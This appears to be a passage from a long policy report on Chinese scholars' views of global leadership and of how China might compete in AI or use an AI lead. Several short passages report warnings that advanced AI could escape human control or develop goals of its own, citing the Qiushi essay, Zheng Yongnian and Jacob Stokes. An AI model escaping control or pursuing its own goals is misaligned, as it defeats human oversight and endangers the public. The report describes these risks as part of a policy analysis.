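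Readers who do not know Chinese see a further selection, because Sinification's editors choose which articles to summarise and which points to stress. According to its *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), the editors draft the summaries with help from AI and then revise them. The digests are very useful, but they are made to be interesting, so an article that repeats the official line is less likely to be included. They probably make the debate look livelier than it would to someone reading everything.

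### Has Xi already decided?

Tsang thinks outsiders pay too little attention to Xi's opinion, which he considers the only one that counts. He told a conference that there is "one single view" of what China wants, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. In his account, Xi has been able to override the Politburo since consolidating power in 2017, and the Party leads universities as it leads everything else. In *What the West fails to grasp about China's strategy*, Tsang (2026) urges America and Europe to study Xi Jinping Thought, Xi's official doctrine, if they want to counter his plans.

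In Tsang and Cheung's ranking of what drives Chinese strategy, keeping Xi and the Party in power overrides everything else. Xi's doctrine and his ambitions for the country come second, and ordinary calculation about the balance of power comes third. If this ranking is right, the scholars have little chance of changing Xi's goals, because most of their arguments about the burdens of leadership, relative strength and the reactions of other states belong to the lowest category. They could still help him reach those goals or justify them.

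Tsang and Cheung think Xi has already decided what kind of global leadership he wants. He wants other countries to recognise China as the pre-eminent power and follow its lead in making international rules, but he does not want to police the world as the United States has done. He would seek this position by winning over developing countries, which form a majority at the United Nations, and by taking Taiwan, which would show that America could not stop him. On their account, Xi's ambition is greater than most of the scholars admit to, but he shares the cautious scholars' dislike of expensive obligations.

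The two authors' reading of Xi is coherent, but parts of it are hard to test. In the interview they speak of Chinese "pre-eminence", but a passage from their book quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *A world captured by China* (2026) describes the aim as making China "a separate power centre", which sounds more like having an equal. They also say that Xi's strategy is unlikely to change much while he rules, because correcting his doctrine could undermine his authority. When China repaired its relations with Canada, Australia and Vietnam and told its most aggressive diplomats to tone things down, they called it fine-tuning. They may be right, but better relations with neighbours and less boasting are close to what Shi had been asking for. If every adjustment counts as fine-tuning, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the strategy had changed.

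The public disagreements can also be read more hopefully, as a sign that the leaders have not settled the questions being debated. ECFR's *Hundred think tanks* points out that rulers who do not have to answer to public opinion still need informed and moderate advice, which think tanks provide. On this reading, leaders let scholars debate when they want ideas from them, but stop debate on questions the leadership has already decided.

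The arguments of March 2026 fit this fairly well. Wei Leijie of Xiamen University called for a concrete timetable for taking Taiwan, while two other scholars at the same university preferred to bind the island to the mainland economically. Zheng Yongnian wanted an "Interventionism 2.0", which would let China act when a host state or a third party threatened its interests abroad, although official doctrine is non-interference. All of them took for granted that Taiwan belongs to China, but they disagreed about how and when to get it. Xi has left himself some room there, with a deadline that Tsang and Cheung put as late as 2050.

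Still, leaders can tolerate an argument for other reasons. They may have decided in secret and see no harm in letting professors talk, or they may want foreigners to hear a threat that officials can disown. Censors also suppressed the Intellisia article while others were freely debating whether the war would help China, so the limit in that case seems to have depended on who was speaking, where, or how bluntly, rather than on the subject.

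Scholars sometimes keep debating a question after an official has given a clear answer. On 8 March 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi rejected the idea of major countries running the world. Eight days later, Xia Liping of Tongji University argued that Trump's talk of a G2 was an opening for China to coordinate with the United States on more equal terms, though not to govern the world with it. In July Zheng went further by calling for a formal G2. If scholars only justified decisions, they would have dropped the term. Either the leaders had not settled how closely to work with Washington, or they cared about the foreign minister's public position but not about what professors called the relationship.

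The evidence supports Tsang's view on China's largest aims, which nobody in these debates openly disputes. But scholars contradict one another, and sometimes the foreign minister, on methods, timing and burdens, which supports the other reading on those questions. Scholars therefore have a real role, because a decision to guarantee another country's security, or to wait twenty years over Taiwan instead of five, would matter a great deal even if the final goal stayed the same.

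### The 2027 Party congress

Public argument will probably be harder to interpret for the next year, as the Party prepares to choose its new top leadership at its 21st congress in October 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026), by Damien Ma, compares the year before the congress to a campaign season, with officials competing for posts out of sight and the Party tightening discipline. Ma expected the Central Committee's meeting in late October 2026 to focus on how the Party governs itself, whereas the equivalent meetings in the two previous cycles had approved five-year plans. He also cites the investigation of Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing, eight years after he retired, as a sign that retirement offers no protection.

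Before the congress, scholars have more reason than usual to repeat Xi's phrases and less reason to propose anything new. If they call for restraint or alliances less often, that will be poor evidence that they have changed their minds or that the leaders have rejected these ideas. Open disagreement will be more informative than usual because it will be riskier, though some of it may really be about who gets which job.

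Ma thinks Xi clearly intends to stay on as Party leader until 2032. If he does, the 2027 congress will not bring the change of leader that Tsang and Cheung think could put his strategy in doubt. But it will still produce a new political report, the long speech in which the leader sets out the Party's view of the world. In his 2017 report, Xi called the momentum for peaceful development "irreversible", and in his 2022 report he spoke of blackmail, containment and blockades. Readers can compare the 2027 report with both, and with what scholars were proposing before the discipline tightened.

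## What do these scholars say about AI and China's place in the world?

China trails the United States in AI. In late 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run) were Chinese, but they were some months behind the strongest American systems. Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI released in the summer, attracted intense attention in Washington, but Moonshot conceded in its technical report that the best closed American models were still stronger overall. A large Chinese lead is therefore hypothetical, and most of the scholars who wrote about AI in 2025 and 2026 asked how China should compete from second place.

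In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, an August 2026 interview in Guancha, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, described where China trails the United States in AI. China's worst bottleneck is advanced chips, including the factories, fast memory and software that go with them. It also has too few top specialists, and its hospitals, factories and laboratories struggle to share data. American private investment in AI was about twenty-three times China's in 2025, by a Stanford count that excludes Chinese state funds. Cai sees American weaknesses too, chiefly slow construction of power plants and grids, and reliance on the Taiwanese company TSMC for the best chips.

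Some commentators are more upbeat. In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian described a growing perception that China was no longer merely catching up and had become one of the world's leading AI powers. A month earlier, Zheng Yongnian had warned against complacency. According to Sinification, he said that American hegemony in AI was growing stronger, and that the American claim that China is only a few days behind flatters Chinese vanity while mobilising resources in the United States. Huang Ping, Zheng's colleague at a university in Shenzhen, judged that Chinese AI had won the battle to be "good enough and cheap" but not the one to be the strongest.

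### Di Dongsheng's plan to win the market

In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di Dongsheng sets out how China could win from second place. He starts by doubting that AI will make a sudden leap. He compares Americans to Daoists seeking immortality, because they expect general-purpose models to reach a moment of enlightenment (the "singularity"), match the best experts in every field and then speed up their own improvement. Di suspects that AI will keep getting closer to that point without reaching it. He expects the American investment boom to reach "hysteria" between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse, and he advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

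In his account, Chinese AI is more like an experienced craftsman. Firms build specialised systems for mines, ports, hospitals and workshops, and charge customers for them from the start. They improve efficiency a little at a time, and the gains add up.

Some of Di's evidence is out of date. He wrote that some firms had found programmers more efficient without AI, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. This removes one reason to doubt that a sudden leap is coming, but doesn't prove that one is. If the AI bubble bursts, that might not help China much. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also expects it to burst, but he points out in Sinification's July digest that the infrastructure it financed will still be in the United States.

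Di's contrast between American dreamers and Chinese craftsmen is also too neat. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies draws the contrast more carefully in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Lu observes that Chinese strategy documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. In Lu's view, China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the whole economy, rather than staking everything on one breakthrough. Lu accepts that this approach takes more effort to coordinate and that nobody can predict when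 breakthroughs will come.

Di rules out a sudden leap and argues that data and cash flow may decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he thinks the country whose AI takes in their data and earns money from them will improve fastest. He therefore wants Chinese developers to keep offering free, open models around the world. He compares this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built strength in rural areas before attacking the cities.

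Di wants the Chinese state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure in the early stages to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. He calls this a "land-grabbing" mentality. His list of exports includes driverless cars, household robots, teaching and surgical systems, and military operational systems.

This would be state-backed commercial leadership. Other countries would follow China because its AI was cheap, and might stay because leaving was expensive. This partly fits the idea of leadership by consent, since nobody has to download a free model, but diplomatic pressure fits that idea much less well. Di does not discuss what China would promise the countries that signed up, such as never to cut off their hospitals' access in a dispute. In Yan Xuetong's view, keeping promises of that kind separates authority from mere power.

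Releasing open-weight models also conflicts with the plan's aim of gaining data and money. Someone who downloads such a model can run it on their own computers without paying China or sending back data. China would have to get both from cars, robots and hospital systems. These would also give it more leverage over users, because a fleet of driverless cars may need updates from its manufacturer, while a downloaded model keeps working even if relations with Beijing worsen.

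The advocates of restraint would question the cost, because selling at a loss pays off only if customers stay long enough for the seller to recover the money. Di also seems to contradict himself. In January 2026 he accepted the complaint that China's export success leaves others no way forward, yet his plan for AI would repeat that success in a new industry. In Sinification's July digest, the editor Yang Ping warns that if Chinese capital and factories destroy poorer countries' own industries, China's strategy towards them will have "turned entirely into its opposite". Yang was not writing about AI, but his warning closely fits Di's plan.

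Cai wants China to behave differently in the same markets. In her August interview, she said middle powers such as France and Japan fear that the United States and China will squeeze out their industries. She said China should become one option among several, so that these countries can bargain better. It should not try to pull them onto its side or replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Following her advice would make Chinese AI easier to trust, but China would give up the control over third markets that Di thinks will decide the competition.

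Zheng, who wants a formal G2, thinks American and Chinese AI could complement each other. In a speech on 23 August 2026, he described American AI as closed, expensive and suited mainly to rich economies, and Chinese AI as open, cheap and better suited to the developing world. This is a reasonable description of the market, but it may not last, because American companies can cut their prices and Chinese companies want rich customers too.

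### Does AI rule out joint leadership?

Yan Xuetong thinks technology is the main reason China and the United States cannot lead the world together. In a lecture in Delhi in March 2026, reported in ThePrint's *There can never be a ‘G2’ with US & China* (2026), he argued that the two countries are too busy competing, above all over AI and cyberspace, to give the world any direction, and that the result is a "G-0", a world without leaders. He said the Cold War was a quarrel over ideology, whereas the present conflict is about technology and cyberspace.

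Yan cited Ukraine as an example of how digital technology changes the balance between states. Ukraine is weaker than Russia in conventional arms, but he thinks European help in cyberspace has partly made up for this. He also said that governments now limit what they buy abroad in the name of "economic security", which was largely an academic idea before Trump.

Yan's forecast of the world up to 2035 extends the same argument. As Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026) summarises it, he expects an entrenched rivalry between two powers, with separate digital spheres, divided markets and more frequent cyber conflict. He also expects AI to lead to overproduction, and middle powers to side with one country or the other depending on the issue. His view has hardened since 2018, when he called for joint leadership.

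The rivalry Yan describes is real, but "never" is too strong a conclusion. During forty years of nuclear rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals and worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Competing over a dangerous technology gave them a reason to manage it together. This cooperation fell far short of joint world leadership, so Yan may still be right about a G2 but wrong about AI.

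Yan told his Delhi audience that America's immigration policy threatens its ability to attract talent. Di worries that China's gifted mathematicians and programmers may decide the AI competition by moving to America for higher pay. If both are right, Trump's visa rules could affect that competition as much as any Chinese subsidy.

Cai told Terry Wu, who interviewed her on 3 April for *AI and New Geopolitics* (2026), that nuclear weapons had concentrated power in a few strategic assets, whereas AI spreads it across connected systems of energy, chips, models and applications. A country that controls a bottleneck in those systems can put pressure on others without having the best model. For Cai, the central question is therefore "not only who leads in AI", but also what kind of system the competition is creating.

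By August she was distinguishing more sharply between the abilities of large models, which she thought spread easily, and chips, computing power, data, platforms and military uses of AI, which she thought remained scarce. So a country whose models were only a few months ahead could still be far ahead in everything needed to run them on a large scale.

Yu Tiejun, president of Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, told a forum in Singapore on 29 September that the United States had many opportunities in technology and "should be more confident" about competing. Ang (2026), in *U.S.-China rivalry risks 'over-securitization of almost everything,' says Chinese strategist*, reports that he pointed to America's deep capital markets. She adds that the top American technology firms made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, against $63 billion for Chinese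 firms. Yu also compared today's nationalism to that of the 1930s and said China wanted to be a stabilising force.

In July, Zheng and Huang Ping gave Chinese readers much the same assessment of American strength as Yu. A sceptic could dismiss Yu's remarks as diplomacy, since China would benefit if a less anxious America eased its chip controls, but Zheng and Huang Ping had no reason to reassure anyone in Washington.

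### Talking to Washington about AI

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Official commentary welcomed the dialogue. Tian, in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, reports that *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), some state media and commentators boasted that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

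Huang Ping saw the dialogue as an opportunity that would soon pass. In Sinification's May digest, he feared that if other countries settled the rules and standards without China, Chinese AI would end up like the Chinese internet, strong at home but cut off abroad. He wanted Beijing to approach each American faction separately, since Trump needs visible successes, the technology right wants access to markets, and Trump's nationalist supporters care about manufacturing jobs. He also wanted China to stay independent in chips and core algorithms at the same time.

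By July, Huang sounded less hopeful. He thought America had so far chosen not to use most of its tools against Chinese AI, and that it could shut Chinese models out of its own and its allies' markets, as it had tried to do with the telecoms company Huawei. He wanted China to prepare by building its open models into as many economies as possible, above all in the developing world. This plan was close to Di's, but Huang's aim was to help China withstand American restrictions.

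Zheng also thinks that dialogue is easier because Americans disagree among themselves. In an interview that Zhou Zhou (2026) published as *Great Powers Don't Fall*, Zheng discussed the state dinner at which the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI, who disagree about open models, sat at the same table. He said that China has competing interests too. Some Chinese companies want to buy Nvidia's chips, for example, while others want complete self-reliance.

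In the same interview, Zheng was more cautious about open models than Di or Huang. He said that publishing a model's parameters need not mean releasing everything without restriction, and that unlimited openness would make risks hard to manage because destructive groups can also use AI. He wanted a wide public discussion of what to open and what to hold back, rather than leaving the decision to companies and engineers alone. If China took this advice, it might have to withhold some models that Di wants it to give away.

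Cai has the most specific agenda for the talks. She would start with the danger that AI could cause a military miscalculation, and wants both countries to affirm that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. She would then look for common ways to test advanced models for risks such as making biological and chemical weapons easier to build or straying from human goals during tasks. She also wants the two governments to notify each other of serious accidents and to discuss not using AI to attack hospitals, power grids and nuclear facilities. She would leave core model capabilities, training data and advanced chips out of the talks.

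This list is modest, as were her colleagues' expectations. After the May summit, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, where Cai is deputy director, said the meeting's value lay in continued dialogue and a shared understanding of bottom lines, not in immediate breakthroughs.

In Sinification's May digest, Wang Wen and Ding Zhuang of Renmin University argue that Western "ethics first" AI standards are a way to hold back latecomers, and that Western states exempt themselves on security grounds. Dai Mingjie of South China University of Technology complains that China is putting AI into entertainment while America puts it into weapons and command systems. Zhang Zhan, political commissar of the National University of Defense Technology, wants China to seize the initiative in AI and turn scientific breakthroughs into deterrence and fighting power. Neither Dai nor Zhang is writing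 about the talks, but their priorities would make agreement on military AI harder to reach.

Di and his colleague Ji Xianbai give another reason for pessimism. They think that big technology firms, investors and the American security establishment have merged into a single interest group that profits from war and resists regulation. If so, an American president who agreed to limits would have trouble enforcing them. This view is hard to reconcile with Zheng's and Huang's account of a divided America, and China's best approach to the talks depends on who is right.

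In September the American government accused Chinese firms of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a response quoted by Sinocism, the Chinese government said it would gladly discuss AI on equal terms, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders have accepted a version of the first item on Cai's list, though she had asked more specifically for human control over nuclear weapons.

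### The *Qiushi* essay

The closest thing to an authoritative Chinese view of AI's dangers is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It is signed Qing Yuan, with no post or institution given. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, creating dangers that might even threaten human survival.

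According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Xi's language is also much milder in the passages Qing Yuan quotes from his July speech on AI. There he calls for awareness of risk and for safe and controllable AI, without mentioning human survival. But *Qiushi*'s website reran the warning on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

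The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic describe. In his essay of 22 September, Zheng called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because it has become part of the environment people live in and could destroy human society if it escaped control. He doubted that people would take the danger seriously until AI caused something like the bombing of Hiroshima.

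Qing Yuan's remedies are milder. The essay recommends better tools for detecting risks, early-warning and emergency systems, and safety limits that nobody may cross, so that AI always stays under human control. It does not recommend slowing down. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that each state should choose its own way of regulating AI. Because rival governments cannot agree on everything, Qing Yuan suggests they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

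Cooperation on flood warnings may build some trust, but it would do little about a model that had escaped its developers. Cai puts military risks first, which fits the danger better. The essay also emphasises developing countries. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of AI venture investment, and wants China and others to provide poorer states with computing power and training. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, founded in Shanghai in 2026, would be one place to coordinate this.

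Qing Yuan also argues that no country can contain AI's risks by itself, because they cross borders so quickly. Qing Yuan does not say so, but if this is true, an AI lead would not make China safe, since a dangerous model could still come from abroad or from China's own laboratories.

### What if China were far ahead?

Di's essay, Lu's article, Cai's two interviews and the *Qiushi* essay all deal with AI at length. None of them discusses what China should do if it were far ahead, and neither do the summaries in Sinification's digests for May and July.

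The most obvious explanation is that China is behind. Di and Lu also see little need to ask how China should use overwhelming superiority, because they do not expect one breakthrough to settle the competition. Cai thinks no single contest will settle it, though she accepts that chips, computing power and military uses are harder to copy than models, and a lasting lead could come from those. The reason may also be political. A scholar who described how China should use such superiority would come close to describing hegemony, and anyone with such a plan might prefer to put it in an internal report.

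Di would limit subsidies and diplomatic pressure to the "early stages" of the competition, but he does not say what terms China should offer once other countries depend on its AI. Jin Canrong said in July that a China strong enough to act as a global superpower should follow the "kingly way" of restraint. He used the same word, *wangdao*, that Yan uses for humane authority. Jin was talking about strength in general, and in Sinification's summary he does not apply the idea to AI.

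Of these scholars, Huang Ping came closest to proposing a rule for how the country with the best technology should behave. He advised China not to restrict foreigners' access to its strongest models. But he was advising a China that faced a blockade, and he argued that an indirect response was the best one available because Chinese power was limited. If China were far ahead in AI, it would no longer have that reason to keep its models open.

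## What does the range of views imply for how the Party might use an AI lead?

Chinese scholars' views on power in general suggest what many of them would say about a large AI lead, though this is partly guesswork. The answer also depends on what a lead would be good for.

### What would an AI lead be worth?

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*. The study assumes that artificial general intelligence exists or soon will, and examines how it would change the balance between China and the United States. Stokes concludes that the country that built it would not automatically dominate the other. That country would first have to use the technology to do valuable tasks more cheaply than it could by other means, and it would sometimes fail.

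He thinks general AI could affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, political upheaval, and loss of control over the AI itself. Loss of control could hurt the leading country most, because a government that rushed its best system into its army and power grid might be the first to suffer if the system malfunctioned.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about a possible American lead, discusses something much bigger, a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a country get its way in every field indefinitely. To gain one over a nuclear power, a country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept, and several difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. So China could have better weapons, cheaper factories and more capable spies than anyone else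 and still have to worry about American nuclear missiles.

China would also need far more chips to get ahead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

### Five ways to use a lead

If the Party did get a large lead, it could use it in at least five ways:

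- Share AI widely to win followers. China would offer strong models, training and computing power on easy terms, and hope for goodwill and support in return.
- Make access conditional on alignment. Governments that backed China over Taiwan, for example, would get the best systems, and others would get older ones or lose their service in a dispute.
- Bargain with Washington. China might offer access or safety measures in exchange for an end to chip controls or for concessions on Taiwan.
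- Secure the regime and nearby regions first. The Party would use AI for surveillance and censorship at home and for military superiority around Taiwan and the South China Sea, and leave the rest of the world largely alone.
- Coerce the world. China would threaten governments everywhere with cyberattacks, economic ruin or force if they disobeyed.

The Party could combine these or move from one to another. Officially, it is committed to sharing. Xi promised in his July speech to provide AI as an international public good, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the *People's Daily* article *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, Xue and Chen (2026) report more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. They also list 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.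 They want the recipients to be able to innovate for themselves.

Liu Shaoshan, a leading Chinese researcher on AI for robots, also wants to give models away, but for a different reason. In *China's AI Gambit*, he treats open models, and the technical standards that come with them, as a way to project power. His precedent is the spread of the internet's basic protocols, which he thinks gave the United States control over discourse around the world. If he is right, sharing models would also give China the means to attach conditions later, even if the people who began sharing them never intended that.

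### What each school's arguments favour

In the table below, an unmarked entry is a position that someone in the school has taken on today's AI. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the school's views on other subjects, which the scholars have not drawn themselves. "Unclear" means that the school's arguments support more than one answer or are not relevant to the question. No entry is a scholar's stated view about a large Chinese lead in AI.

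| School | Share widely | Conditional access | Bargain with Washington | Nearby regions first | Coerce the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane authority (Yan Xuetong) | Favours† | Accepts if the rules are the same for all† | Doubts joint leadership | Favours, by consent† | Opposes† |
| Shared leadership (Fu Hua's team, Xue and Chen) | Favours | Opposes† | Prefers the United Nations | Unclear | Opposes† |
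| Winning the market (Di Dongsheng) | Favours | Accepts† | Doubts it would work† | Unclear | Unclear |
| One option among several (Cai Cuihong) | Favours | Opposes | Favours | Unclear | Opposes† |
| G2 (Zheng Yongnian) | Favours, with safeguards | Unclear | Favours | Accepts† | Opposes† |
| Firmer China (Jin Canrong) | Unclear | Accepts† | Unclear | Favours† | Opposes† |
| Marching west (Wang Jisi) | Favours† | Unclear | Favours† | Favours, to the west† | Opposes† |
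| Restraint from cost and fear of coalitions (Shi Yinhong) | Only where it pays† | Opposes† | Favours† | Opposes pressure on neighbours† | Opposes† |
| Restraint from principle (Zhang Yunling) | Favours† | Opposes† | Unclear | Opposes† | Opposes† |

Eight of the nine schools have arguments against coercing the world, but applying those arguments to an AI lead is an inference in all eight cases, because the scholars were writing about a China that could not coerce the world.

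The scholars disagree most about whether China should make access to its AI conditional on how other countries behave. Yan thinks a leading state should punish states that break international norms, so he could accept cutting off a government that used Chinese AI to invade its neighbour. But cutting off a government because it voted against China would be the kind of double standard he associates with hegemony. Jin wants China to compete harder for the loyalty of small and middle powers, and giving loyal partners better AI would be an obvious way to do that. Cai has come closest to ruling this out, since she does not want China to use AI to pull other countries onto its side.

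The size of China's lead matters a great deal for bargaining. Yuan Luming, a research assistant at a Fudan University centre, introduced a Chinese translation of a report by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) highlights the report's point that China and the United States both want to avoid losing the ability to decide their own course. This gives them something to negotiate about as long as each can threaten the other's independence. If China were far ahead, it would have less to fear and so less reason to make concessions.

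The column on nearby regions covers only half of the fourth use. The other half is using AI to keep the Party in power, and these scholars say little about it because they write about foreign policy. Di is a partial exception. He warns that AI is dividing people into those who control it and those it controls, with the second group poor, ignorant and living in a carefully designed illusion. He would judge whether a country is truly socialist by the gap between the two groups' lives, and he does not exempt China. He is arguing against one kind of domestic control, though he presents the argument as social theory and does not mention the police.

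### Would the arguments for restraint survive?

The scholars who want China to do less abroad argue from its weakness, the cost of leadership, the danger of hostile coalitions, and principle. An AI lead would affect each argument differently.

Of the arguments against seeking global leadership, an AI lead would most undermine the claim that China is too weak. Da Wei, quoted on the Sinica Podcast's *What Does China Want*, thinks China lacks the capability to fill the vacuum left by the United States. An AI lead could supply much of that capability, but unevenly, since software can find weaknesses in a foreign network long before it can provide an ally, a naval base or a crew with combat experience. Still, a scholar who opposed seeking leadership only because China was weak would have to reconsider.

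Yan's formula, which multiplies a state's resources by the quality of its leadership, gives one reason for caution even then. The rising state in the earlier example had resources of 70 and a leadership multiplier of 1.2, for a capability of 84. If AI raised its resources to 90 but success made its leaders overconfident and the multiplier fell to 0.9, its capability would drop to 81. These numbers are invented, but Yan does believe that leaders grow more impulsive after long periods in power. A government that owed its success to one technology might well also become worse at admitting mistakes.

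The cost argument against seeking leadership would weaken too. A country that spends $20 billion on commitments abroad and gets back $18 billion is overstretched. If AI let it provide the same services for $15 billion, it no longer would be. But its government might then take on more commitments and be overstretched again within a few years. Cheaper services also would not remove Deng's worry that a leader loses the initiative, because more countries would ask China for help if it had more to give.

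Yan describes a different kind of limit in Synapse's *China has no intention to replace US as a global leader* (2026). He explains that Beijing's stated position is to respond to what America chooses to abandon, without seizing its leadership. That limit depends on Washington, so if the United States abandoned enough, China could take over most of its role and still claim to have kept to the policy.

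A lead's effect on the fear of coalitions is less obvious. It might make a hostile coalition less dangerous, or tempt its members to change sides. Anthropic expects something similar from an American lead. It thinks the lead would make the United States and its allies more attractive partners, and that their coalition would then grow and strengthen the lead. Anthropic makes this argument only about democracies, but a government choosing between two suppliers of medical AI might care more about quality and price than about whether the supplier's country is a democracy.

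A lead could also frighten other countries into acting together. They would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to end their existence as countries. Li Yan, of the state think tank CICIR, warned of a milder danger, more intense geopolitical competition, after Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) wrote that this could result from the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few technology giants. A Chinese breakthrough would probably have a similar effect. Stokes advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing general AI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

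AI aside, the American realist Stephen Walt (2025) argues in *Hedging on Hegemony* that a Chinese bid for hegemony in Asia would probably fail and that Beijing would be unwise to attempt it. The United States could help its Asian partners resist.

These fears would be strongest while the lead was still growing, because other countries could still do something about it. The Party would therefore have good reason to behave modestly in that period, whatever it planned to do later. Restraint at that stage would be weak evidence of what its leaders wanted, because Deng's policy of keeping a low profile would suit both leaders who wanted only security and leaders who were waiting until nobody could stop them.

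Some scholars object to Chinese leadership on principle, and greater strength would not answer their objections. Zhang Yunling would still think that all major powers, including China, tend towards hegemony and need outside constraint. Jin Huimin, a literary theorist whose views appear in Corvinák's *Chinese Political Thought Between Nation and World* (2023), argues that China will be truly cosmopolitan only when it accepts that it is one nation among others and stops claiming to be exceptional. Xue and Chen apply a similar principle to AI, writing that a few technologically powerful nations must not dominate its governance and that a technical advantage must not become a political one. They were plainly thinking of the United States, but the same rule would apply equally to China if it took the lead.

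It would do so only if China's leaders believed it, and so far they have had little chance to show that they would keep such a rule when it worked against them. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall observe that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has become more active and taken greater risks as its capabilities have grown, and they point to its clashes with neighbours. Their letter concerns China's power in general, but if the same pattern applied to AI, a lead could make China bolder without any change in what its leaders want.

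### Why does nobody call for world domination?

No mainstream scholar openly urges China to dominate the world. Among well-known writers, Colonel Liu Mingfu comes fairly close, though he is a soldier rather than a mainstream scholar. According to *Will China's Dream turn into America's Nightmare?* (Saunders, 2010), Liu wants China to replace the United States as the dominant military power. An article in The Hindu says that many foreign analysts dismissed Liu and other hard-line military thinkers as marginal when his book appeared, but that these thinkers came to look more mainstream under Xi. Still, being the strongest country is a smaller ambition than giving orders to all the others.

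Jiang Shigong, a law professor at Peking University, comes closer in theory. His 2019 essay on empire suggests that China will fill the vacuum left by the failure of the American and Soviet empires, according to Reading the China Dream's *Jiang Shigong on Empire* (2019). Corvinák reads the same essay as a prophecy of a China-centred "world empire 2.0". Jiang sees no danger in this, because he believes that Chinese culture reconciles opposites while Western culture imposes itself on others. That belief would excuse almost any use of an AI lead, because it implies that Chinese power by its nature cannot dominate and so needs no limits.

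But Jiang sounded different in a talk at Fudan in June 2023. In *World Empire and the Return of Civilization*, he counts the British Empire as the first world empire and the American as the second, and names no third. He says that China will not reclaim lost territories or rebuild the sphere of influence of the old tribute system, and that it will defend the United Nations. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found a more acceptable way to put the same idea.

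The gap could reflect what scholars want or what they can print. Censorship affects hard-liners as well as critics. The Jamestown Foundation's *A New Type of War of Unification* reports that censors removed sections of Colonel Liu's 2020 book on building a world-class army, even though the Central Party School published it with an official endorsement. The complete text first appeared in a Japanese translation in 2023. A professor who favoured world domination would therefore probably not say so in print.

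Di discusses the idea of using AI to dominate other countries, but attributes the ambition to Americans. He writes that they hope superintelligence will let them deliver a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for the way an advanced civilisation crushes a less advanced one. He is much blunter about China's own economic aims, and in *China's AI Moment* he calls the battle for industrial leadership zero-sum. So a Chinese professor can publicly want China to beat every other country in industry, but none of the mainstream scholars says they want China to rule those countries.

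There is also evidence that many of these scholars really don't want China to dominate. Some give detailed reasons against dominance when a stock phrase would have satisfied a censor. Zhang Yunling says he gave the foreign ministry much the same advice he gives the public. This is evidence of Zhang's own views, but he has no control over what the Party would do with an AI lead.

### How much does an open debate prove?

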